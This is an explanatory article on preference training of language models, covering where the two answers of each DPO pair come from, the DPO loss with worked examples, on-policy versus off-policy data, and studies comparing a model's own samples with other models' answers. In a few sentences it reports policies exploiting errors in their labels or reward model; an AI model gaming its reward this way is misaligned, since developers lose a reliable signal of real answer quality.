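# Preference pairs sampled from the model being trained and ranked by people or stronger models

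## What a preference pair is and where its two answers come from

A language model is a program that continues text. After its first training, on a very large body of writing, it continues a question in whatever way resembles that writing, which may not give a useful answer. Developers then train it further in a series of stages known as post-training. One of these stages, preference training, uses comparisons, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label on the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that these judgments are often easier to collect than expert answers.

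Developers have taken the two answers from people, from other companies' models, and from the model being trained. In the early work, they usually used the model being trained. Many developers stopped doing this in 2023, when ready-made collections of pairs became available, but a good number returned to it from 2024.

### One prompt, two answers and a label

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a preference pair with a prompt asking for places to visit in Paris. One answer recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises the traveller to skip Paris and see the French countryside. A labeller who wants the question answered marks the Notre-Dame answer as chosen and the countryside answer as rejected. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make one preference pair, and a training set may hold a hundred thousand pairs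 or more.

Most pairs are less clear-cut. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* prints several summaries of a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who wonders whether he is too old to start gymnastics. Two of them contain the same question in nearly the same words, but one also mentions that he lives in San Jose. Sensible people could disagree about which is better, so any method that learns from their choices needs to allow for some randomness in those choices.

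### Policy, reward and the Bradley-Terry assumption

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. For a given prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*). Researchers usually work with the logarithm of that probability, which turns the product into a sum. The policy draws its tokens at random from the token probabilities, so it can give two different answers to the same prompt and supply both halves of a pair.

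Before preference training, developers normally put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. The SFT model can already answer questions, though imperfectly. Preference training starts from this model, and developers usually keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how much the model being trained, called the policy, has changed.

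To get from labels to training, most methods assume that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, r. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, then makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B a logistic function of the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Giving each answer one score assumes a single consistent ranking, so the scores can't represent a group of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

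A reward model is a network that learns these scores from labelled pairs. Its training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the policy learns to write answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how much their probability distributions differ.

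### The DPO loss and one pair worked through

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and divides by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But the formula also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

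r(answer) = β log [π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] + β log Z

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. Z depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference between their rewards. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β × { log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] } )

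With β = 0.1, a common setting, the loss at the first step is −log 0.5, or 0.693, because the policy and the reference model are identical and both log-ratios are zero. If some steps later the chosen answer's log-probability is 2 above the reference, the answer is about seven times as likely as before. If the rejected answer's log-probability is 3 below the reference, that answer is about a twentieth as likely as before. The difference between the log-ratios is then 2 − (−3) = 5. Multiplying it by β gives a margin of 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.474.

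The pair now also has less influence on training. DPO weights each pair by how badly the policy orders its two answers, and this pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. With β at 0.5, the same movement would have produced a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.079, so moving further could reduce the loss only slightly. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to the reference model.

The loss depends only on the difference, so it would again be 0.474 if the chosen answer had *fallen* by 1 and the rejected one by 6. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert shows a real run on a small model, Olmo 1B, in which the gap between chosen and rejected answers widened while the probability of the chosen answers drifted down. The probability that both answers lose has to go to some other text, and the pair gives no information about what that text is.

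Who or what wrote the answers matters partly because a pair directly adjusts the policy only on the two texts it contains, and the policy may be very unlikely to write either of them. Guo and colleagues checked this with a preference dataset whose answers came from GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model. They generated more answers with Google's PaLM 2 and measured the probability GPT-2 Large assigned to each set. GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower probability to the PaLM 2 answers than to its own, both chosen and rejected.

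### Who wrote the answers, and when the labels came

Writers often merge two distinctions common in the literature. Data is on-policy if the answers came from the current policy or a version recent enough to differ little from it, and off-policy if they came from an older version, another model or a person. Feedback is online if fresh answers are labeled during training, and offline if the labels were fixed before training began.

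Papers use "online" and "on-policy" differently. Guo and colleagues call learning online only if the current policy wrote the answers *and* the labels were collected on the fly, so their definition of "online" largely includes being "on-policy". Winata and colleagues divide methods into online and offline, then divide only the online ones into on-policy and off-policy. The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* sorts the whole field mainly by what it terms trajectory provenance, meaning which model or person produced the text. Separating the question of who wrote the answers from the question of when they were labeled makes it easier to classify what developers do.

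| Practice | Who wrote the answers | When the labels came | As the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public dataset | Other models or people (off-policy) | Before training (offline) | The answers may fit poorly from the start, and the fit is never renewed |
| Pairs sampled once from the SFT model | The policy as it stood before training (on-policy at first) | Before training (offline) | The pairs go stale |
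| Pairs resampled in rounds | The policy at the start of each round (nearly on-policy) | Between rounds (online across the run, fixed within a round) | The pairs go stale within a round, and the next round replaces them |
| Pairs resampled at every step | The current policy (on-policy) | At every step (online) | The answers keep pace |

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" cause the most confusion when pairs are sampled once from the SFT model. Many reports call such data on-policy, which it is at the first training step. Guo and colleagues classify it as off-policy because the policy changes from the first update onward while the pairs stay fixed. Both descriptions are defensible. How much the difference matters depends on how far the policy moves from the SFT model, which depends largely on β and the length of training.

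New labels can also come from an outdated reward model. A reward model trained on answers from an earlier version of the model being trained will still score the current version's answers, but these may differ from anything in its training data. Guo and colleagues raise this objection to methods that sample new answers without updating the reward model.

### The procedure in outline

A round has five steps, and a sixth turns it into a loop. Most of the figures below come from *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of Japanese models whose training recipe is about as simple as these get.

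1. Collect prompts. The LLM-jp-4 developers took most of theirs at random from the SFT data and added one source of safety-related instructions.
2. Sample answers from the policy. They drew four per prompt at temperature 1.0, a setting that leaves the model's own probabilities unaltered.
3. Form pairs. They set the best of the four answers against the worst, and threw out pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other.
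4. Label the better answer. A second language model, gpt-oss-120b, gave each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 10, with a separate prompt for safety.
5. Train the policy on the pairs with the DPO loss or a relative of it. One pass through the data is often enough: *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a single pass over more than 100,000 pairs, with β at 0.1.
6. Sample new answers from the updated policy and repeat.

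Steps 3 and 4 can happen in either order. OpenAI's raters in 2020 saw two summaries at a time, so each pair had to be formed before they could label it. A judge that scores answers singly can score all four before a pair is formed, as gpt-oss-120b did. Step 6 is optional, and the LLM-jp-4 developers left it out.

### From summaries to DPO and back to fresh samples

OpenAI's summarisation work of 2020 followed this pattern with people as labellers. About 80 contractors compared summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model learned from their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the policy against the reward model. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way outperformed one with 12 billion that had only imitated human-written summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a wide range of instructions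 and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. For that project, 40 contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from SFT models and some from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The paper notes that the cycle could run continuously, with new comparisons from the current best policy each time. Anthropic ran such a cycle on a roughly weekly schedule in the same year. In both OpenAI projects, the pairs trained only the reward model. The policy learned from the reward model's scores on answers it had just written, however old the pairs were.

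DPO, published in May 2023, removed the need to sample during training. This meant it took little compute and was stable, but the policy learned only from the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues began their outline of the method with two answers sampled from the reference model, but added that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets. They suggested that anyone without access to the model behind a dataset should first fine-tune on its chosen answers, to narrow the mismatch with that model. Reuse became the common practice. Lambert dates the spread of DPO to the fall of 2023, with the open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, and credits much of it to UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences labelled by a strong model.

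By the end of that year, researchers were already trying to return to fresh samples. In February 2024, Guo and colleagues published a version of DPO, which they called online AI feedback, that samples two answers from the current policy at every step and has another model label them. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3, released that July, went through six rounds of training; each ended with DPO, and its best models supplied answers for the next. Other developers combined fresh samples with answers from other models. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took answers from a pool of 22 models for Tülu 3, from November 2024, and had GPT-4o judge them. Lambert adds that the project studied the effect of including answers from the model being tuned.

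### How common the practice is now

Developers of small and mid-sized open models now commonly sample answers from the model being trained, though they often mix in other sources. *Ministral 3* (2026), which covers models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, describes sampling two answers per example from the current policy at every training step and ranking them with a reward model. Its developers found this significantly better than both SFT alone and offline DPO, and particularly useful against answers that never end.

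Index SLM's developers tried both human-written and model-written refusals of unsafe requests in their preference pairs. The SFT model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training it to prefer them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Neither problem occurred when the developers prompted the SFT model to write the refusals. They still built their instruction-following pairs by hand.

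Some preference pairs mix answers from the model being trained with answers from other sources. For *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), Liquid AI sampled five answers per prompt from its SFT model, added the one or two answers already in the dataset, had a jury of language models score them all, and broke ties in favour of the model's own answers. In *Thomson* (2026), the chosen answer is always the best from a pool of open-weight models, and the model being trained supplies the rejected answer only when its own attempt ranks third or lower. Public preference data is also still in use. The preference data for *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, started with public collections, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared open DPO datasets and combined parts of them into a better mixture.

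These reports cover only developers who publish their methods, and the largest open models are trained differently. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an interview from June 2026, Timbers says that DPO began to disappear from leading recipes after DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, as preferences moved into the reward used for reinforcement learning. He names Ai2's Olmo 3 as the exception, and its pairs came from other companies' models. So developers at that scale have mostly stopped using stored pairs, but they train more on the model's own samples. Reinforcement learning depends on those samples, and so does a distillation method now spreading among these developers, in which specialist models correct text that the student has just written.

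Lambert hypothesizes that DPO mainly corrects minor flaws left by SFT on other models' output, so a developer with a cleaner process gains less from it. Timbers suspects that fashion also played a part, since Nvidia reported large gains from an old-style human-preference stage in its Nemotron 3 Super model.

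## What a model gains from comparisons of its own answers

Developers compare the model's own answers, even though a stronger model or a careful person can often write better ones, because training on a pair directly changes only how likely the model is to write the two answers in it. A pair therefore helps most when the model is likely to write those answers.

### A toy policy with three answers

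Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 60% of the time, B 39% of the time and C 1% of the time, and B is the best of the three. Training should move probability from A to B.

Suppose the training pairs came from elsewhere and compare C with a fourth answer, D, which the policy almost never writes. If the policy keeps a separate score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities, a DPO update on C and D changes only those two scores. If C becomes twenty times as likely relative to A and B, the policy then writes A 50% of the time, B 33% and C 17%. The ratio of A to B is still 1.54, and the user gets the best answer less often than before. A thousand more pairs of this kind would provide no information about whether B is better than A.

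If a policy answers A 60% of the time and B 39%, two samples include one of each 47% of the time (2 × 0.60 × 0.39). Most other pairs offer nothing to compare, because both samples are A (36% of the time) or both are B (15%). When a pair includes both and the labeller prefers B, a small update is enough to make B the policy's most common answer. Raising B's score by 0.5 and lowering A's by 0.5 makes the policy answer B 63% of the time and A 36%. With β at 0.1, that update lowers the DPO loss on the pair only from 0.693 to 0.644.

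This method works less well when the model rarely produces the best answer. If C were the best answer, two samples would include it only 2% of the time, so nearly all the training would go into choosing between A and B. Drawing 64 samples instead would raise the chance of seeing C at least once to 47%.

### What the toy policy leaves out

Two theory papers prove versions of the toy result. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO step doesn't change an answer's probability if no pair contains that answer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states the practical consequence that if the pairs leave out a very good answer, DPO cannot directly make it more likely. Neither theorem accounts for similarity between answers.

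Similarity between answers matters a great deal in a neural network, because the network has no separate score for each answer and an update on one pair changes weights that every other answer depends on. If C is better than D because it gets a date right, and B gets the same date right where A doesn't, training on C and D may well make B more likely too. Kim and colleagues looked for this effect by training a model for one step on a single pair. The chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one less likely, and unrelated answers hardly changed, as their theorem predicts. But an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely.

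Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested how much depends on this kind of sharing in *The Importance of Online Data*. They built an artificial problem with 100 answers, described each answer by 16 numbers, and generated 10,000 labelled pairs from 50 of the answers. The best answer was not among those 50, but DPO still made it more likely, while the preferred answers in the training pairs became less likely. A fall in the probability of chosen answers, like the one in Lambert's Olmo run, can be harmless if the lost probability goes to better answers. In another version, with 500 answers and no shared description, the pairs covered half of the answers. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about their quality.

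Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Pairs written by other models teach a policy something, as the success of Zephyr-Beta and its successors shows. But their effect on the answers the policy usually writes depends on how the training generalises, which is hard to predict.

### The initial shift and the gradual shift

Guo and colleagues distinguished two mismatches between the preference pairs and the policy. The initial shift exists before training starts, because the answers came from a source other than the policy. The pairs of C and D are an extreme case. The gradual shift, or off-policy drift, develops as training changes the policy, so that even its own earlier answers are no longer typical of it.

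Stored pairs become less useful as the policy drifts. Suppose training on A and B has moved the toy policy to probabilities of 0.90 for B, 0.08 for A and 0.02 for C. Among fresh pairs with two different answers, about one in five would now compare B with C, but in a set of pairs stored at the start, fewer than one in fifty do. The stored set keeps covering a comparison that the policy has largely learned and contains little data on the one that is becoming more important.

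The two mismatches need different remedies. Sampling all the pairs once from the SFT model removes the initial shift, and fine-tuning first on a dataset's chosen answers, as Rafailov and colleagues suggested, reduces it. Neither prevents drift, which requires new samples during training. Many of the experiments from 2024 removed both mismatches at once, so their results can't be attributed to fixing either one alone.

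### What an offline method has to assume

Song and colleagues put the case for fresh samples in terms of coverage, a concept from reinforcement learning. Coverage describes how well the source of the training answers includes whatever another policy might write. To measure it for a given policy π, one takes the largest value, over all prompts and answers, of

π(answer) / π_ref(answer)

Here the pairs are sampled from the reference model π_ref, so there is no shift at the start of training, which favours the offline method. In the toy example, π_ref writes C with probability 0.01, so a policy that always wrote C would have a probability ratio of 1/0.01, or 100. If π_ref wrote D with a probability of one in a million, a policy that always wrote D would have a ratio of a million.

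*Global coverage* means that one bound, K, holds for every possible policy. *Local coverage* requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result. With global coverage, the gap between the DPO policy and the best policy is at most proportional to K√ε, where ε is the average squared error in DPO's implied rewards on the reference model's answers. If K is a million, this guarantee is of little use. They proved a bound of the same form for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty measured on fresh samples, but that bound needs only local coverage, so its K is never larger and can be much smaller.

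Their proof that DPO can fail uses three answers, of which the reference model writes only two. Suppose the ideal policy would write A 20% of the time and B 80%, and DPO's implied rewards are too low by 0.01 for both. With β at 0.1, each answer then gets e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of the probability it should have, which is 18.1% for A and 72.4% for B. The difference between the two rewards is unchanged, so the DPO loss is the same as the ideal policy's. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which appears in no pair and could be terrible.

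An online method would correct this, because if the policy began to write the third answer, that answer would appear among its samples and the KL penalty would reduce its probability. The guarantee requires that the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits and that the local bound be reasonably small, which a limit on KL divergence does not ensure. It also applies to reinforcement learning against a reward model, and Song and colleagues left open whether the same argument extends to versions of DPO that sample and label new pairs.

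Experiments with a hybrid method called HyPO tested the effect of fresh samples separately from the effect of labeling them. HyPO computes the DPO loss on stored pairs and uses fresh, unlabeled answers only for the KL penalty. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% with GPT-4 as judge, against 44.4% for plain DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 49 instead of 69. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO. Fresh samples therefore helped even without labels, though HyPO still fell short of full reinforcement learning on the summaries.

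*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) takes up the case that Song and colleagues left open. In its analysis, the error of an offline method shrinks in proportion to √(K/n), where n is the number of pairs and the starting policy fixes K throughout training. On-policy DPO works in batches. After a first batch of roughly K pairs, the updated policy is closer to the best one, so the next batch covers the good answers better. In the toy policy, C turns up in 2% of the first draws of two answers. If C is the best answer and the first batch raises its probability to 10%, it turns up in 19% of the next draws. According to the paper, ordinary sampling is enough to improve coverage in this way, without the special exploration techniques that earlier theory had added.

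### Online and offline DPO before human raters

Guo and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison to test online AI feedback. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the PaLM 2 models they used. In detail, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Take a prompt from an existing preference dataset and ignore the stored answers.
2. Sample two answers from the current policy, at temperature 0.9.
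3. Ask a labeller, the larger PaLM 2-L, which answer is better. Ask in both orders and average the results, since language models tend to favour an answer for its position.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss, treating the two answers and the label as fixed.
5. Go back to the first step with the updated policy.

The offline runs used the same loss on the stored answers and their human labels. For the final comparison, three human raters scored answers from the best online and the best offline model on each of three tasks.

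| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Mean quality, online (1–5) | Mean quality, offline (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The same pattern held for IPO and SLiC, two losses related to DPO. On the summaries, their online versions won 65% and 71% of comparisons against their offline versions.

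Guo and colleagues also tracked the summarisation runs over time, using Google's Gemini Pro as the judge. Offline DPO improved quickly at first, but its win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply at about step 3,500. Online DPO overtook it after step 4,000 and kept improving. This late decline can't explain the results in the table, because the human raters saw the best model from each run.

The labels might explain online DPO's advantage over offline DPO. PaLM 2-L labelled the online pairs and people labelled the offline ones, so the experiment changed the labeller along with the answers. When Guo and colleagues used smaller labellers on the summarisation task, the advantage disappeared. In comparisons judged by Gemini Pro, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with labels from PaLM 2-L, 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. Human raters scored the PaLM 2-XS version about the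 same as offline DPO, at 3.41 against 3.46. Sampling fresh answers evidently doesn't make up for a weak labeller. Isolating the effect of fresh answers requires an experiment in which both methods learn from labels from the same source.

### Equal information and an equal KL budget

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judgment and used it to relabel four public datasets. The offline method trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method used the same pairs to train a much smaller preference model, which then labelled new answers from the policy. Both methods therefore relied on the same labels from the 11-billion-parameter model. Both also used the IPO loss, which pulls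 the gap between the log-ratios of the two answers in a pair towards a fixed target.

They compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, which prevents a method from looking better merely because it moved the policy further. They also tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline method, but used a single configuration for the online method.

With both methods, win rates on all four datasets first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, because a heavily optimised policy starts to exploit errors in its labels. But online training generally gave better answers at the same KL divergence, and its best result was higher on every dataset. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chat Arena, a collection of chatbot comparisons by members of the public.

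Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training uses a wider range of answers | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena |
| The stored answers are too poor | Have the finished online policy write both answers, then relabel them | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
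| Offline policies are worse at recognising the better answer | Compare each policy's accuracy on pairs with its win rate | Almost no relation |
| A loss that contrasts two answers is at fault | Imitate the winning answer of each pair instead | The gap remained, except on Chat Arena |
| A larger policy would close the gap | Use policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The most informative test shuffles the saved pairs. In their original order, they reproduce the online run exactly, because each batch reaches the policy at the stage when it would have written those answers. Shuffling keeps every answer and label but changes when the policy sees them. Only heavy shuffling hurt the results, which suggests that developers can use answers from a slightly older version of the policy.

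Tang and colleagues describe this as evidence that data coverage isn't the explanation. That seems to contradict Song and colleagues only because the two groups mean different things by coverage. The shuffled set contains the answers from one online run. An offline run on that set takes a different path and, even when the data is varied, can drift towards texts that no pair contains, which is the failure in Song and colleagues' proof.

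Offline training on the finished online policy's answers barely helped, even though they were much better than the SFT model could write. These answers resemble C and D in the toy example, since the starting policy rarely writes anything like them. Tang and colleagues got better results from pairs in which the SFT model wrote at least one answer. The original datasets were also hard to beat, and the SFT model had already learned to imitate both answers in every pair they contained.

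Offline training also produced policies that were better at classifying answers but worse at writing them than online training did. Either kind of policy can classify a pair of answers by picking the one whose probability has risen more, or fallen less, since the SFT stage. The offline policies picked the better answer in 60 to 70% of the stored pairs, while the online policies did so in slightly less than half. During offline training, the probability of the chosen answers fell, but that of the rejected answers fell more, which is enough to classify the pair correctly but doesn't make the policy more likely to write the good answer. In online training, the policy was already likely to write both answers, so the same loss changes what it writes.

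The policies in most of these tests had 770 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and all of the tests used a model in place of people. The gap narrowed in the larger policies, which is a reason not to assume the effect is as large in current models.

### When fresh samples matter most

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when on-policy sampling helps. They began with artificial tasks that rewarded answers only for their length, so they always knew the right outcome. To control how stale the answers were, they used 64 answers per update and varied how many the policy generated in each round of sampling. With 64 per round, every update used fresh answers, while with 256, the later updates used answers from an older policy.

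Tajwar and colleagues studied one task in which the best answers were the shortest, which the starting model seldom wrote. Fresher samples led to faster learning and better final results. The effect was larger when the researchers also truncated most of the answers in the preference data, so that the data no longer resembled the starting model's output. In another task, the best answers were of average length, which the model already wrote often, and freshness made almost no difference. The researchers also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions with simulated human preferences, and fresher samples again earned higher rewards.

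With B at 0.39 in the toy example, one set of pairs sampled from the starting policy already contains the comparison that matters, and resampling adds little. If C is the best answer, the policy has to reach it in stages, and each stage needs new samples. Sampling the pairs once may therefore be enough to make a model choose more reliably among answers it already gives, but moving it towards answers it rarely gives takes several rounds.

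The word "suboptimal" in the title of Tajwar and colleagues' paper refers to the rejected answers. The paper compares DPO with a method that only imitates the chosen answers. The two did about equally well when the best answers were already common, but DPO did much better when they were rare, because it also lowers the probability of the worse answer. A policy's own mistakes are useful as rejected answers because it would otherwise keep writing them. Tajwar and colleagues also sampled several answers from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. On the tasks with rare best answers, this method learned faster and ended with better results than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, or offline DPO.

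### The model's own answers against another model's

Later studies have put limits on these results. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answer largely decides how well DPO works. When they kept the chosen answers fixed and varied the rejected ones, performance changed little. When they kept the rejected answers fixed and improved the chosen ones, performance rose consistently. Their theory gives a reason. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

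(π_w / π_l)^(1/β) × π_ref

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of the chosen and rejected answers. If β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected answers, this is simply π_w, so the trained policy writes like the source of the chosen answers and no better. A policy that learns only from its own samples can therefore improve only as far as its best samples allow in any one round, and some models gain more from other models' answers. This fits poorly with Tang and colleagues' finding that excellent answers barely helped. Part of the difference may be that they replaced both answers in each pair, while Pan and colleagues replaced one at a time.

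In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (May 2026) compared training a model on its own answers with training it on another model's. They sampled 64 answers per prompt from EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, and scored them with an external reward model. They paired the highest-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with a rejected answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean. After DPO on these pairs, EuroLLM-9B scored above its starting point in 10 of 14 settings (seven languages, trained separately and together), gaining at most 3.6 points. When they repeated the procedure with answers written by aya-3B, another multilingual model, the gains reached at most 1.7 points, and several results were flat or slightly negative.

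Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the origin of the answers rather than their quality. The experiment can't establish that, because aya-3B has a third of EuroLLM-9B's parameters and may write worse answers. The difference is also small. When they trained on all the languages together, the average gain across the seven was about 0.4 points with the model's own answers and 0.2 with aya-3B's, and in Danish aya-3B's answers did better. The results agree with the earlier evidence on the initial shift but strengthen it only slightly.

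*CROCO* reports contrary evidence on drift from a test on Danish. Offline DPO on pairs sampled once from EuroLLM-9B gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and held the gain, while a version that sampled new answers during training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the online policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model. They also cite a proof by Pan and colleagues that online DPO reduces to SFT on the chosen answers, but the proof covers a simplified setting in which the chosen answers stay fixed and only the rejected ones are new. The online run also drew 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, and Zhang and colleagues call the result suggestive. The result conflicts with the Ministral 3 developers' experience with models of similar size.

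## When answers from other models serve better, and what they carry over

Some models write good answers so rarely that labellers find little difference in quality between two of their answers. These models can learn more from other models' answers, but they can also pick up those models' habits, including some that nobody would notice by reading the data.

### Two rounds in every order

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with two rounds of DPO. In each round they used either the model's own answers or other models' answers from UltraFeedback, and they tried all four combinations. To get the model's own answers, they sampled two from the current policy for each UltraFeedback prompt. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs, so only the source of the answers differed.

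Meta had already put Llama-3-8B-Instruct through preference training, while Zephyr-7B had only been through SFT. Phi-2 was the smallest model, at 2.7 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues did its SFT themselves. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
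| Outside | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |
| Own, then outside | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Outside, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from other models' answers. Zephyr gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from other models'. Phi-2 lost 1.6 points with its own answers and gained 0.2 with other models', but its scores were so low that these results are weak evidence either way.

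The order of the answers mattered as much as their source. Llama-3 did best with its own answers in both rounds, and starting with outside answers lowered its score by 4 points. Zephyr did best with outside answers first and its own second, scoring 14 points higher than when it used its own in both rounds. After Zephyr's first round of outside answers, a second round of them added only 3.0 points, while a round of its own added 12.5.

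Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy rarely writes anything the labeller would rate highly, so it needs diverse pairs that show what the labeller prefers. The toy policy is in this stage when C is the best answer but appears in only 2% of pairs. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the policy writes good answers fairly often, and the quality of the pairs matters more than their diversity. On this account, Llama-3 was in the fine-tuning stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after a round of training on outside answers, and Phi-2 never reached it.

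To check that diversity and quality were responsible, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both answers in each pair came from one model, as they do when a policy samples its own, but that model was not Zephyr. GPT-4 judged the Llama answers better than UltraFeedback's chosen answers 59% of the time, after an adjustment for length. In the first round, the Llama answers added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers and less than half as much as UltraFeedback. In the second round, after UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, much more than repeating UltraFeedback but 4 points less than Zephyr's own answers.

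This supports the two stages, but it also leaves a role for on-policy sampling. Llama-3 scored higher than Zephyr on AlpacaEval even after Zephyr's first round, so answer quality can't explain why Zephyr then learned more from its own answers. The word "diversity" is also imprecise. Sun and colleagues measured it as the difference between the log-probabilities a model assigns to the chosen and rejected answers, which indicates little about how varied their content is.

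### A test for choosing between own and outside answers

Sun and colleagues turned their account into a test that a developer can run before each round:

1. Take a sample of prompts from the outside dataset, with the two stored answers to each. They used 2,000 prompts.
2. Sample two answers to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the labeller compare each of the policy's answers with each of the stored answers, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
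4. Work out the share of comparisons that the policy's answers win.
5. Train on the outside answers if the share is below one half, and on the policy's own answers otherwise.

Suppose the policy answers a prompt with P and Q, and the stored answers are X and Y. The labeller prefers P to X, but prefers Y to P and both stored answers to Q. The policy has won one comparison out of four. With 2,000 prompts there are 8,000 comparisons, and the Zephyr SFT model won 40% of them, or about 3,200. The rule was therefore to train it on outside answers, which did give the larger gain. The whole test cost about 3% as much computing as one pass of DPO over the full dataset. (A caption in the paper gives the formula for the score with the two counts swapped, but the algorithm and the results only fit together if the score is the share won by the policy's own answers.)

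Llama-3 won 62% of its comparisons at the start and Phi-2 won 23%, so the rule was right for both. Sun and colleagues later added two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Across the five models, each tested at the start and after a round of either kind, the rule picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, although some differences were less than a point.

The rule failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Zephyr then won 58% of the comparisons, so the rule was to continue with its own answers, but these added 5.5 points while outside answers added 8.5. Sun and colleagues attributed the difference to quality, since Zephyr's answers won only 46% of length-adjusted comparisons with UltraFeedback's chosen answers when GPT-4 was the judge. Zephyr's answers had grown by more than half during that first round, and PairRM may have scored them higher because of the extra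 length.

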